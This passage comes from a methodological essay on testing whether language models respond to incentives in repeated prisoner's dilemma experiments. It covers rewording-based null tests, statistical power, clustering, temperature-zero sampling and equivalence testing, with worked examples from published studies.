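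They propose a different null hypothesis. Instead of assuming that the new prompt has the same answer probability as the old one, the test assumes that it has a probability which some irrelevant rewording of the old prompt could also have produced. For a choice between two options it works as follows:

1. The researcher decides which rewordings of the original prompt count as irrelevant, and draws m of them.
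2. The model answers each rewording r times, which gives estimated cooperation rates p̂₁ to p̂ₘ.
3. The model answers the new prompt r times, which gives the rate p̂′.
4. The test statistic is the distance from p̂′ to the nearest of the other rates, T = min |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|.
5. If T exceeds a limit ε, the researcher concludes that the change goes beyond what rewording produces.

The limit ε has to be large enough to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 5%. To set it, Acharyya and colleagues first use a small pilot sample to estimate the lowest and highest rates that rewording produces. They then look for the combination of ε, m and r that gives the best guaranteed chance of detecting a real difference within a fixed number of calls. If r stays the same, adding rewordings can make the test more likely to miss a real difference, because each one is another chance for a noisy estimate to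 land near p̂′ by accident.

Suppose four wordings of a prompt with w = 0.01 produce cooperation rates of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. A researcher changes w to 0.5 in the first wording and observes 30%. The nearest old rate is 35 points away, so rewording is an unlikely explanation. If the new rate is 85% instead, it matches the second wording's rate at w = 0.01, so rewording could explain it and the result is null.

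But this second result would not show that the model ignores w. Cooperation might have fallen by 10 points in all four wordings, to 85%, 75%, 65% and 55%, a consistent response to the incentive. The test would miss this because it compares the result from the new prompt with the whole spread of results from the old ones. To find out whether w matters at all, a researcher should use every wording at both values of w and compare the two results for each wording. Acharyya and colleagues use a more demanding test, of whether the incentive matters more than the phrasing does.

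The answer also depends on which rewordings the researcher treats as irrelevant. If these include both the prose and the bulleted personas of Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate can be 98% or 23% in the same game. The method assumes that rewording could produce any rate between these two, so it would not count a fall from 98% to 30% after a change in δ as a response. With a narrower set of rewordings, the test could detect this fall. The researcher therefore has to choose the set before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards could make the same change look large or negligible.

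### Incentives that never reached the model

A null result does not show that a model ignores an incentive if the model was never told about it. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, for example, the prompts never stated how long the repeated prisoner's dilemma would last. The researchers discovered the omission when they checked their records, and the second version of the paper withdraws the comparison with backward induction.

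The same check also uncovered an error in how the program recorded replies. The experiment limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that reasons at length in hidden text before it answers, often used up the limit and returned an empty reply. The program recorded an empty reply as a defection in 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 decisions, and the first version described these as "strategic defection timing". The error made cooperation across all the models seem to decline to 76% over the course of the game, while among genuine answers it stayed close to 90%.

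Studies commonly record a defection when a model's reply is unreadable. Ye and colleagues do so after one retry, and Han and colleagues after three failed attempts. This default can distort the measured cooperation rate when a change in the prompt also changes how often replies are unreadable. For instance, a longer explanation of the stopping rule could lead to longer reasoning and more empty replies, which would be recorded as defections. Han and colleagues flag any run in which more than 2% of decisions come from the default, and failures at or below that rate could not account for changes of 20 points or more. Experiments on incentives should report the failure rate separately for each value of δ and each payoff table.

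Prompts can also contradict themselves. In the Arabic and Chinese versions of the payoff-scaling experiment, the four outcomes are penalties but the goal is to maximise a reward. A model that took the goal literally would misread the penalties as rewards, as some models may have done at the smallest scales. The contradiction cannot explain the scale effects in general, because four of the five main models were most sensitive to scale in English, where the instructions are consistent. But it makes comparisons between the languages unreliable.

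Researchers can catch many of these problems by asking the model about the game. Duffy and colleagues quizzed their students before play. Researchers could likewise ask a model what each player earns in all four outcomes, how likely another round is, and whether it knows which round is last. Separate calls are best for this, since a question about the stopping probability just before a choice would draw attention to it. The checks that Han and colleagues report instead confirm that the program scored the games correctly, for example that a player's results depended strongly on the other player's cooperation. They note that this does not test whether the models understood the game.

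Passing a quiz would rule out a misreading, but it would not show that the model uses the information when it chooses. GPT-4o mini once quoted the chance of termination correctly and still recommended cooperation. A null result is still much more interesting from a model that can state δ, the payoffs and the expected length than from a model that has not been quizzed.

### Playing the part of a student

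The prompt in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* casts the model as a student in Dal Bó's 2005 experiment and tells it that "This is not a practice; you will be paid!" The model actually receives nothing. It could choose for itself or predict what a student would do. If its training data described the experiment, it might also reproduce the published pattern.

In the last two cases, cooperation that rose with δ would show that the model can predict how people respond to δ, not that the incentive affects the model's own decisions. That ability is useful for simulating laboratory experiments but is a poor guide to how the model would act as somebody's trading agent.

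The results do not look much like successful imitation, since the models differed from the students both at δ = 0 and in their response to the step from 0.5 to 0.75. But the models may still have been imitating students poorly, which could either hide a response or create one. For example, a model imitating a friendly student might cooperate at every δ because the role seems to require it. Running the same games without the persona, with a new cover story and with payoffs that no famous experiment has used, would show how much the imitation matters. The new payoffs would need the same two thresholds as the old ones to keep the incentive the same.

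Other prompts encourage imitation less obviously. The standard description in Ye and colleagues names the repeated prisoner's dilemma and labels the choices "Cooperate" and "Defect". Pal and colleagues use neutral labels, but both experiments use Axelrod's well-known payoffs.

### Written reasons as evidence

A model's explanations of its choices might reveal whether it responded to the incentive or to something else. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros analyse nearly 32,000 written reasons and argue that the models' reasoning about the time horizon drives their choices.

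There is a good case for this. The models wrote the reason before the letter, so the reason was part of the input when they chose. The content of the reasons also fits the difference in behaviour between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini at a 75% chance of termination. At a 25% chance, Gemini cooperated less when its reason mentioned the horizon.

An opponent's defections could explain the pattern at 25%. Looking only at first moves would avoid this problem, because the prompt for a first move is the same every time. If Gemini defected more often after first-move reasons that mentioned the horizon, differences in the history could not be the cause.

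Even then, we would not know which part of the reason mattered. A model that ends its reason by recommending defection will usually go on to write the letter for defection, whatever grounds it gave. The remark about the horizon might have led the model to that recommendation, or the model might have been likely to defect anyway and written a plausible argument for it. And if a model reasons in hidden text before it writes the visible reason, as Kimi K2 does, the hidden text may determine both the choice and the explanation.

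Written reasons are also likely to leave out some real causes. Changing the persona from prose to a bulleted list lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points, so the format affected its choices. But a model asked to justify a defection would probably mention the payoffs or the opponent rather than the bullet points, and a researcher who counted such references would conclude that the incentives were responsible.

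An experiment could test the causal claim directly. The researcher would take a reason that mentions the horizon, delete or reverse that part and any recommendation that follows from it, and let the model continue from the edited text to a choice. If the choices stayed the same, the remark about the horizon probably did not decide them. If they changed, that would show at least that the text can influence the choice, though an edited reason is not one the model wrote. A second condition would ask for the letter without a reason. If the model still responded to w just as strongly, it would not need the written reasoning to do so. If it stopped responding, that would be the best support so far for Payne and Alloui-Cros's argument.

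## How many games it takes to detect a response

Even a carefully worded comparison can miss a response if it has too few independent observations. Judging by human results, lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.5 should reduce first-round cooperation by about 39 percentage points among experienced players and 8 among beginners. With 50 independent calls at each value of δ, a researcher would almost certainly detect a 39-point response but would miss an 8-point one about seven times in eight.

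### The smallest detectable effect

The significance level is the chance that a test reports an effect when there is none. Researchers usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance that the test reports an effect when there is one of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the test can detect with a chosen power, usually 80%.

Suppose an experiment estimates the difference between two cooperation rates, and the estimate has a standard error s. At the 5% level, the test reports an effect when the estimate is more than 1.96s from zero. If the true effect is Δ, the estimates spread around Δ in a roughly normal distribution, and 80% of them lie above Δ − 0.84s. For 80% of them to pass the test, Δ − 0.84s has to equal 1.96s, so

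Δ = (1.96 + 0.84)s = 2.8s.

With n independent observations per condition and true rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error is

s = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n],

which is about √(0.5/n) when both rates are near 50%.

| Independent observations per condition | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.4 | 63 |
| 30 | 12.9 | 36 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 28 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 20 |
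| 390 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 1,570 | 1.8 | 5 |

The top row is only a rough guide, because two rates 63 points apart can't both be near 50%. In the lower rows, halving the detectable effect takes four times as many observations.

Several of the null results described earlier used sample sizes like those in the upper rows of the table. Kundu and colleagues took ten samples per decision when they rescaled the payoffs. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, each model made 32 first-round choices at each δ. If a model's cooperation had risen from 17% to 36% between δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75, as people's did, a test with 32 independent choices per condition would have had about a 42% chance of detecting the rise.

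Low power also distorts significant results. With 50 calls per condition, an observed difference must be about 20 points or more to be significant. If the true response is 8 points, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least two and a half times the true response, and about 2% of significant estimates have the wrong sign. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, illustrate this with a comparison of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A test with 100 people detects the preference more than 80% of the time, while a test with 25 detects it about 30% of the time, and its significant results tend to exaggerate the preference.

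Card and colleagues found underpowered comparisons throughout the language-processing research of the time. One widely used test set, with 147 examples, could reliably detect only improvements of about 5.3 percentage points or more over the best system. The papers that claimed improvements on it reported an average gain of 1.7 points. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of all the improvements they examined came from comparisons with adequate power.

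They also warn against calculating power after an experiment from the effect it observed. That calculation makes every null result look underpowered, because the observed effect was small. The effect size should come from theory, human data or what would matter in practice. Human data are useful here because they give effect sizes that a researcher can fix in advance.

### Floors and ceilings

A response is usually harder to detect when the rate p is near 0% or 100%. The standard error shrinks as p approaches either limit, because p(1 − p) shrinks, but the response usually shrinks faster.

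A language model gives each token a score. When it chooses between two letters, the probability that it picks the letter for cooperating is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is that letter's score minus the other's. If a shorter expected game lowers d by 1, a model that started at 50% cooperation falls to 27%, and about 66 independent calls per condition are enough to detect the drop. The same change in d moves a model that started at 99% only to 97.3%, and detecting that takes about 1,000 calls per condition.

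The stopping-probability data of Pal and colleagues contain many such extremes. They cover five models in five situations, and at w = 0.01 the count of cooperative answers is exactly 0 or 50 in 20 of the 25 combinations. In eight of these it is 0, so the fall that theory predicts at higher w could not appear. In the other twelve it is 50, so the count could fall, but a modest fall would be hard to detect in 50 calls.

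A researcher can avoid this by choosing a game in which the model cooperates in some runs and not in others. In the payoff experiment of the same paper, where x is what a player gives up by cooperating, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in 24 to 40 of its 50 first moves at every x from 4 to 8. If a researcher added different stopping probabilities to one of those games, the count would have room to rise or fall. If the provider reports token probabilities, the researcher can also detect a fall from 99% to 97.3% without drawing thousands of answers, but only for models that answer without reasoning first.

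### One trend instead of many pairs

Most of these experiments use more than two values of δ, and comparing the values in pairs wastes much of the data. Suppose the true cooperation rates at four equally spaced values are 65%, 55%, 45% and 35%, with 50 independent calls at each. A test of two neighbouring values detects their 10-point difference only 18% of the time, compared with 88% for a test of the two extremes. Testing all six pairs raises the chance of a false positive, and correcting for this by dividing the 5% significance level by six reduces the power to 69% for the extremes and 5% for neighbours.

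A trend test instead fits a straight line through all four rates and checks whether its slope differs from zero. In this example it has 91% power. Some of the gain in power comes from using the two middle values, but most comes from running one test rather than six.

GPT-5's answers in the payoff experiment show the difference in real data. These are the numbers of times, out of 50, that it returned to cooperation after exploiting its partner:

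| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative answers | 32 | 30 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 16 | 6 | 13 | 11 |

Only one of the eight steps between neighbouring values, from x = 6 to x = 7, is significant by itself, and it isn't significant after correcting for eight tests. A researcher who looked only at neighbouring values could report that GPT-5 does not respond to the cost of cooperating. But the fitted line falls by 5.9 percentage points for each additional point of cost, a slope 6.6 times its standard error if the calls are independent.

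Trend tests can miss a response that changes direction. GPT-4o's counts after mutual defection were 17, 17, 30 and 13 as w rose. If the values of w are treated as equally spaced, the best-fitting line through these counts is almost flat, but a joint test of whether all four rates are equal gives a p-value of about 0.003, again treating the calls as independent. For payoff rescaling, where theory predicts no change, Han and colleagues used a joint test of all ten scales for each model. For δ, theory predicts a direction, so the trend test should come first.

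The researcher also has to choose the spacing of the values before seeing the data. In the game of Pal and colleagues, the cooperation rates predicted for experienced people are nearly linear in δ, so δ is a sensible scale. A researcher who expects a jump at a threshold would do better to compare the values above it with those below.

If a study needs all the pairwise comparisons, the correction should cover all of them. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, does this by default, so users cannot correct only for the comparisons they choose to report.

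### Rounds are not separate observations

All these calculations assume independent observations, but decisions within a game are not independent. A player who defects in round three is more likely than average to defect in round four, and so is its partner.

Suppose a game yields m decisions, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²]/m² = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

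The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys that interview several people from the same household or district. Dividing the number of decisions by the design effect gives the number of independent decisions that would provide the same amount of information.

With 40 games of ten rounds and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 400 decisions provide about as much information as 73 independent ones. For a comparison of two such conditions, treating all the decisions as independent gives a minimum detectable effect of 10 points, but the correct figure is about 23.

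Doubling the number of games always doubles the information, but making each game longer hardly helps. As the number of decisions per game (m) grows, the information in one game approaches that of 1/ρ independent decisions, where ρ is the correlation between decisions in the same game. If ρ = 0.5, that limit is two decisions, so 40 games can never provide more information than 80 independent decisions, even if each game lasts a thousand rounds.

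The correlation between rounds of the same game, ρ, differs between models, so the same number of games can be enough for one model and too few for another. In the payoff-scaling data of Han and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 usually mixed cooperation and defection within a game, whereas Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 often cooperated throughout or defected throughout. If a model always makes the same choice throughout a game, ρ is 1 and ten rounds provide no more information than one.

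The two players in a game react to each other, so their choices are not independent either. Han and colleagues therefore treated the whole game as the unit. To calculate an interval, they drew games at random with replacement, kept all 20 decisions from each game together, recomputed the result, and repeated this 1,500 times. Each game also had counterparts at the nine other payoff scales, with the same personas and requested random seeds. When they treated each set of ten matched games as a single unit, none of their conclusions changed.

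Games can depend on each other too, if they belong to the same run. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, studied five agents that spend energy on every token they generate and earn it by answering questions. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own energy in one condition and the group's total energy in the other. Each condition had only five runs of up to 30 rounds, so it could produce 750 decisions, which the researchers pooled to calculate how often agents chose each action. But the agents remembered earlier rounds and advised one another, so decisions within a run could depend on each other.

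Both conditions used the same five random seeds, so a researcher can pair the runs. If the change of goal had no effect, the chance that all five pairs would differ in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. A test that uses only the direction of the differences therefore cannot reach the 5% level, however large the differences are. Hansen and colleagues did see a conspicuous change, as agents with the group goal began donating energy to revive others. Five runs can be enough to make a change that large believable, but they are too few to show much about whether a small change occurred.

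Ignoring dependence seems to be common in evaluations of language models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Nominal 95% intervals would then contain the true value only 57 to 76% of the time, and tests at the 5% level would give false alarms 24 to 43% of the time when there is no effect.

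The usual remedy is to calculate clustered standard errors, which allow observations in the same group to be correlated. Observations should be grouped by game if the researcher sets δ separately for each game, or by tournament if all games in a tournament share one δ. With few groups, however, even clustered standard errors are too small. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum. It puts the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test at 8 to 12% with 11 to 20 groups.

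This kind of dependence is hard to put into a formula before the experiment, because one early defection can change the rest of a game. Card and colleagues recommend simulation instead. For a repeated game, a researcher could program players whose willingness to cooperate changes with δ by a chosen amount, let them play as many games as the budget allows, analyse the results as planned for the real experiment, and repeat this a thousand times. The power is the share of simulated experiments that find a significant effect in the right direction.

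### Fifty calls at temperature zero

Repeated calls with the same prompt raise a similar problem, and Pal and colleagues' settings make it worse. They used a temperature of 0 for every model except GPT-5. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3, they also limited sampling so that, in practice, the model could choose only the most probable token. For the other three models, they fixed the random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, at 42. They chose these settings to get nearly deterministic answers, but they describe the 50 calls in each condition as independent trials.

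If the settings worked perfectly, all 50 calls would return the same answer and the last 49 would add nothing. This almost happened with Claude. Besides the experiments on stopping probabilities and payoffs, Pal and colleagues tested ten versions of their basic prompt, nine of which added a sentence such as "Think about winning" or "Be a saint". Together these experiments give 125 counts for Claude, and all 50 answers agree in 124 of them. In the exception, Claude was told to "Play like a pro" and cooperated in 5 of the 50 calls after having exploited its partner. Each of the other 124 counts is therefore close to a single observation of one prompt.

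Temperature 0 and a fixed seed did not make every model repeatable. In 50 identical trials each, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated 41 times on the first move, and Llama cooperated 28 times after mutual defection. This is probably because providers process many requests together, and the way they are grouped causes tiny rounding differences. These differences can change which letter a model picks when two are almost equally probable, and can change the reasoning of a model that reasons before answering.

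Such a count does not measure the model's probability of cooperating. At temperature 0, a model that assigns the cooperative letter a 51% probability might choose it every time, and one that assigns it exactly 50% might choose it anywhere from never to always, depending on rounding. Calls made close together may also run under the same conditions on the provider's computers, so even mixed answers may not be independent.

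There is some reason to worry about this, because the supplement gives two conflicting figures for GPT-4o after mutual defection at w = 0.01, 17 and 41 cooperative answers out of 50. If both figures come from real batches of calls with the same prompt, they differ by nearly five times the standard error for independent calls. An error in one of the tables would also explain the difference.

A researcher can check for such problems with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model under the same condition, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does. Here, the researcher would run the same prompt with the same δ in two separate batches, preferably on different days, and apply the planned test. If far more than 5% of such comparisons show a significant difference, the standard errors are too small.

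Sampling at temperature 1 without a fixed seed makes repeated calls much more informative about a single prompt. Each answer is then close to an independent draw from the model's probabilities, so 50 answers estimate the cooperation rate to within about 14 percentage points either way, but only for that prompt.

### Wordings are also a sample

Ye and colleagues found that harmless changes of wording or layout can shift cooperation by tens of points. The response to δ may also differ between wordings, so if a researcher wants to know how a model responds to δ however such a game is described, the chosen wording is one draw from a large set.

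Suppose the researcher tests K wordings, each at both values of δ, with n independent calls per wording and condition. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true response across wordings, and suppose the cooperation rates are near p. The variance of the average response is

τ²/K + 2p(1 − p)/(Kn).

The first term comes from the choice of wordings and the second from the randomness of the answers. Increasing n shrinks only the second term. If τ is 15 points, ten wordings leave a standard error of 15/√10, or about 4.7 points, even with a million calls for each wording. The minimum detectable effect is still about 13 points, or about 15 if τ has to be estimated from only those ten wordings.

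The number of wordings therefore matters much more than the number of calls. With τ at 15 points and rates near 50%, 500 calls per condition give these results:

| Wordings | Calls per wording and condition | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 15.3 | 43 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.7 | 16 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.8 | 11 |
| 500 | 1 | 3.2 | 9 |

The 15 points are an assumption, because none of the experiments on δ tested several wordings at several values. The closest evidence comes from Han and colleagues, who ran every payoff scale in five languages and treated each language as a different prompt. Within every model, the range of cooperation rates across scales was about twice as large in the most sensitive language as in the least sensitive. Responses to δ might vary less, but even with τ at 5 points, a single wording leaves a minimum detectable effect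 of 14 points.

Researchers can estimate τ from their own data if they make several calls per wording. With 50 calls per condition for each wording and rates near 50%, sampling alone gives the estimated responses a standard deviation of 10 points across wordings. If the observed standard deviation is 18 points, τ is about √(18² − 10²), or 15 points.

A study should use every wording at both values of δ, so that differences between wordings in the general level of cooperation cancel and only differences in the response remain. If the researcher instead wrote ten new wordings for the second value, and the level varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 30 points, that variation alone would add a standard error of √(2 × 30²/10), or about 13 points. Evaluations of model accuracy benefit from pairing for the same reason. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language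 Models* credits Wang (2025) with showing that comparing two models question by question can be several times more powerful than comparing their averages.

The wordings also have to be reasonably independent. If a program makes 500 versions of a prompt by swapping synonyms in five templates, the versions from one template will probably share its peculiarities. The number of independent wordings is then closer to five than to 500, and the researcher should resample whole templates when calculating an interval.

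If the question concerns a single prompt, such as the one a company has written for its trading agents, many calls with that prompt are enough and τ can be ignored. Testing a claim about the model requires a sample of wordings. Testing a claim about language models in general also requires a sample of models, and the same formula applies with models in place of wordings. The five models that Pal and colleagues tested are a small sample for that purpose.

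### Do cheap samples solve the problem?

Model responses cost so little that low power might seem easy to fix by collecting more of them. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (Yang, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, makes this case for a related purpose, estimating how people would respond on average. It shows that the power of a standard test rises with the sample size, and notes that researchers can generate more model responses "at near-zero marginal cost". In one example with an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a study of 100 people detects the effect 51.6% of the time, and a study of 1,000 model responses detects it more than 99.9% of the time.

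The calculation is correct for independent responses. With N responses and a standard deviation of σ, Yang takes the variance of the estimate to be σ²/N. If the effect also varies between wordings, the variance is

τ²/K + σ²/N.

Suppose τ is 0.1σ, half the size of the effect, and all 1,000 responses come from one wording. The variance is then 0.01σ² + 0.001σ², and the power of a correct test is about 48% instead of more than 99.9%. With infinitely many responses, the power would rise to 51.6%, the same as in the study of 100 people, because a single wording contributes as much variance as the average of 100 independent people.

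A researcher with only one wording cannot estimate τ and will probably use σ²/N anyway. If the effect averages zero across wordings, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate will then report an effect in about 55% of experiments with 1,000 responses. Collecting more responses raises that rate, because it gives a more precise estimate of the effect under that one wording.

Yang's argument also uses two kinds of sample. The theorem that the model's estimates approach the true human averages assumes a growing amount of representative training data. The power calculation increases the number of answers drawn from a trained model, which adds no training data and so cannot correct anything the model learned wrongly.

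The paper does allow for part of this. Its procedure first estimates the model's bias from at least 500 paired human and model responses. It rejects the model if the bias is as large as the effect of interest, since no number of responses could then help. In a worked example, the procedure lowers the cost of a survey from $16,000 to about $4,006, of which $6.49 pays for the 3,246 model responses and the rest pays for the human responses. Yang also recommends repeating the calibration with reworded instructions and shuffled response options, but as a separate diagnostic check. The sample size formula does not include the variation this check reveals.

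Collecting more responses does help if researchers spread them over many wordings. In the example above, replacing one wording with ten, at 100 responses each, reduces the variance to 0.002σ² and raises the power from 48% to about 99% with the same total number of responses.

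## How to show that a response is absent

To show that a model doesn't respond to an incentive, a researcher needs a test that can reject the assumption that the response is large enough to matter. The usual significance test assumes no effect, and can only reject that assumption or fail to reject it. A larger sample makes a null result from this test more informative, but still doesn't make it evidence of absence.

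### Why p > 0.05 is not enough

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the incentive has no effect. A high p-value means the data would be unsurprising if there were no effect, but they might be just as unsurprising if there were a large one. With ten independent calls at each value of δ, a true fall in cooperation from 65% to 35% produces p > 0.05 about seven times in ten. Small and noisy experiments also produce p > 0.05 more often than careful ones, so accepting it as evidence of absence favors badly designed experiments.

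Corliss, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The Most Difference in Means*, distinguish strong null results, which leave only negligible effects plausible, from weak ones, which leave a wide range of effects plausible. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, report one of each. They studied why a new version of a language model scores the same research proposal differently from the old version. In one experiment, they gave both versions the same list of facts about each of 128 proposals. This narrowed the gap between the versions' scores by 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.16, so a large benefit from the facts is unlikely.

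In another experiment, both versions received a short "certificate" naming defects that human reviewers had found. With two pairs of models, the certificates narrowed the gap by 0.21 standard deviations more than mismatched certificates did. Zhang and Yang then repeated the comparison with a third pair, using 33 proposals, and estimated an effect of −0.08, with an interval from −0.49 to 0.33. This result is inconclusive, because the interval includes the original 0.21 and the replication could reliably detect only effects of about 0.59 or more, nearly three times as large. An appendix to the paper tells readers to treat the result as inconclusive, although the main text calls the replication null and one table describes the original finding as an effect "that a replication killed".

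### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test requires a margin M, the largest effect that would still count as negligible. Its null hypothesis is that the true effect is at least M in either direction. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) traces the method to drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug must show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. The standard version, which Donald Schuirmann described in 1987, consists of two one-sided tests.

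Suppose an experiment estimates a change d in the cooperation rate, with standard error s. The first test asks whether the data rule out a fall of M or more, and the second whether they rule out a rise of M or more. At the 5% level and with a reasonably large sample, both succeed if

(d + M)/s > 1.645 and (d − M)/s < −1.645.

Rearranging gives d − 1.645s > −M and d + 1.645s < M, so the ordinary 90% interval, d ± 1.645s, must lie entirely between −M and M. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error at its own end. The true effect can't be both a large fall and a large rise, so the chance of wrongly declaring absence stays at 5% or less.

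The sample size follows from the same condition. If the true effect is zero, 80% of estimates fall within 1.28s of zero. For all of these to pass, M has to be at least 1.645s + 1.28s, or about 2.93s. With n independent observations per condition and cooperation rates near 50%, s is √(0.5/n), so

n = 0.5 × (2.93/M)².

For a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives about 430 observations per condition if the true effect is zero. That is only slightly more than the 390 or so needed to detect a true 10-point effect. If the true effect is half the margin, the test for absence needs almost three times as many as the 430.

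| Margin (points) | Fewest observations with which identical rates would pass | 80% power if the true effect is zero | 80% power if the true effect is half the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 540 | 1,710 | 4,950 |
| 10 | 140 | 430 | 1,240 |
| 20 | 34 | 110 | 310 |

All these figures are per condition and assume independent observations. If ten-round games have a design effect of 5.5, as in the earlier example, 430 independent observations are equivalent to about 2,400 decisions, or 240 games, at each value of δ.

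A result can also pass both a test for a difference and a test for equivalence. With 10,000 independent calls per condition, a 3-point fall would be highly significant and still lie well inside a 10-point margin. It would then be sensible to conclude that the model responds, but too little to matter for the purpose for which the margin was chosen.

### Where the margin comes from

The best way to choose a margin is to work out how large an effect would change the decision that depends on the result. Knopov and Shvai compared two methods of training an image model, one of them harder to build and tune. They judged that an improvement of less than 0.01 on their measure of accuracy would not justify the extra work, so they made 0.01 the margin. They admit that they chose the margin when they analysed the runs and should have chosen it beforehand.

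The company with the marketplace of trading agents could reason the same way. Suppose longer contracts cost it as much as a 6-point rise in cheating would. They are then worth introducing only if they raise cooperation by at least 6 points, so 6 points is the margin. The company needs to rule out only a rise that large, which takes one of the two tests and about 860 observations per condition. Ruling out an equally large fall as well would take about 1,190.

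For a general claim about a model, the margin can be based on human behaviour. It should be a fraction of the human effect, because a margin equal to the full effect could classify a model as unresponsive even if it responded nearly as much as people do. Half is a reasonable choice, although no statistical rule requires it. When w rises from 0.01 to 0.5, half of the predicted human response is about 20 percentage points for experienced players and 4 for beginners. Near 50% cooperation, the 20-point margin requires about 110 independent observations per condition and the 4-point margin about 2,700, so the researcher has to choose the human comparison group in advance.

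Percentage points can also mislead near 0% or 100%. A rise in defection from 1% to 10% is within a 10-point margin, but it means ten times as many defections, each of which can end cooperation for the rest of a game. If a model almost always cooperates, the margin should be narrower or defined as a ratio of the two defection rates.

Critics object that any margin is arbitrary, since two reasonable people may choose different margins and reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Corliss and colleagues respond by reporting a value c such that, given the data, the true difference lies between −c and c with 95% probability. Readers can then treat the effect as negligible only if their own margin is larger than c, without reanalysing the data.

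Zhang and Yang similarly report, for each null result, the smallest margin that the data would have passed, which is 0.14 standard deviations for the facts and 0.43 for the replication with certificates. They call these values "exclusion bounds" and explain that they are not declarations of equivalence, because they come from the data. Every experiment passes at some margin, so if researchers could choose the margin afterwards, every result would count as showing absence. Reporting the smallest margin removes the need for everyone to agree on one, but each reader still has to judge how large an effect matters.

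### Whether the experiment could have succeeded

After a null result, researchers sometimes calculate the power their test would have had if the true effect were equal to the observed one. This adds nothing to the p-value. In a test of two proportions with a normal approximation, both numbers depend only on z, the observed effect divided by its standard error. The "observed power" is very nearly the chance that a new estimate centred on z exceeds 1.96, and each p-value corresponds to exactly one such chance:

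| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.38 | 14% |
| 1.00 | 5% |

Every non-significant result therefore has an observed power below about 50%. Among these results, higher observed power goes with a lower p-value, which means the data fit "no effect" less well, so higher observed power does not make a null result better evidence of absence.

Power at a fixed margin depends on the margin, the sample size and the variability of the data, not on the observed effect. It can reveal that a design never had a real chance of showing absence. With 50 calls per condition and cooperation rates near 50%, the 90% interval for the difference between conditions is about 33 points wide. This is too wide to fit between −10 and +10, so even identical counts would fail to show absence at a 10-point margin.

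Knopov and Shvai had too few runs to show equivalence. They trained the image model twice with each method, and the average scores differed by 0.006. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times as wide as the equivalence window of ±0.01. They then simulated experiments with the variability they had observed and no true difference between the methods. Two runs per method were enough to show equivalence in only about 3% of the simulations, and it took 12 runs per method to reach 80%.

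The figure of 12 holds only if the methods are exactly equal. If the true difference were the observed 0.006, 12 runs would succeed only 36% of the time, and 80% power would require about 42 runs. The variability is also uncertain, because two runs per method are too few to estimate it well. Knopov and Shvai calculate that the required number could range from 4 to several thousand, and describe 12 as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

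They recommend estimating the variability with a pilot of four to six runs per method, then running a fresh experiment of the calculated size. They tested this procedure on a public collection of 1,000 copies of one image classifier, each trained from a different random seed. With a pilot of five runs per method and a target of 80% power, the procedure succeeded only 66% of the time, because small pilots usually underestimate the variability. Using the upper end of an 80% confidence bound on the pilot's variance raised the success rate to 80%, but it also raised the average total from 34 runs to 50.

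The same applies to games between language models when whole runs are the independent units. A researcher who runs only one or two tournaments at each stopping probability learns almost nothing about how much tournaments vary, however many decisions each one contains. Such a study can detect a very large response, but it has little chance of showing that there is no response.

### The stopping-probability data again

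Pal and colleagues published counts, so anyone can calculate which verdicts their data support. The table compares w = 0.01 with w = 0.5, uses an illustrative margin of 10 points and treats the calls as independent. Its intervals and verdicts are calculated from the published counts and do not appear in the paper.

| Model and situation | Cooperative answers at w = 0.01 | At w = 0.5 | Change in points (95% interval) | Verdict |
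|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first round | 49 of 50 | 10 of 50 | −78 (−90 to −66) | Response |
| GPT-5, after exploiting its partner | 43 of 50 | 9 of 50 | −68 (−82 to −54) | Response |
| GPT-4o, after mutual defection | 17 of 50 | 13 of 50 | −8 (−26 to +10) | Undetermined |
| Claude Sonnet 4, first round | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0 (−7 to +7) | Absent for this prompt |

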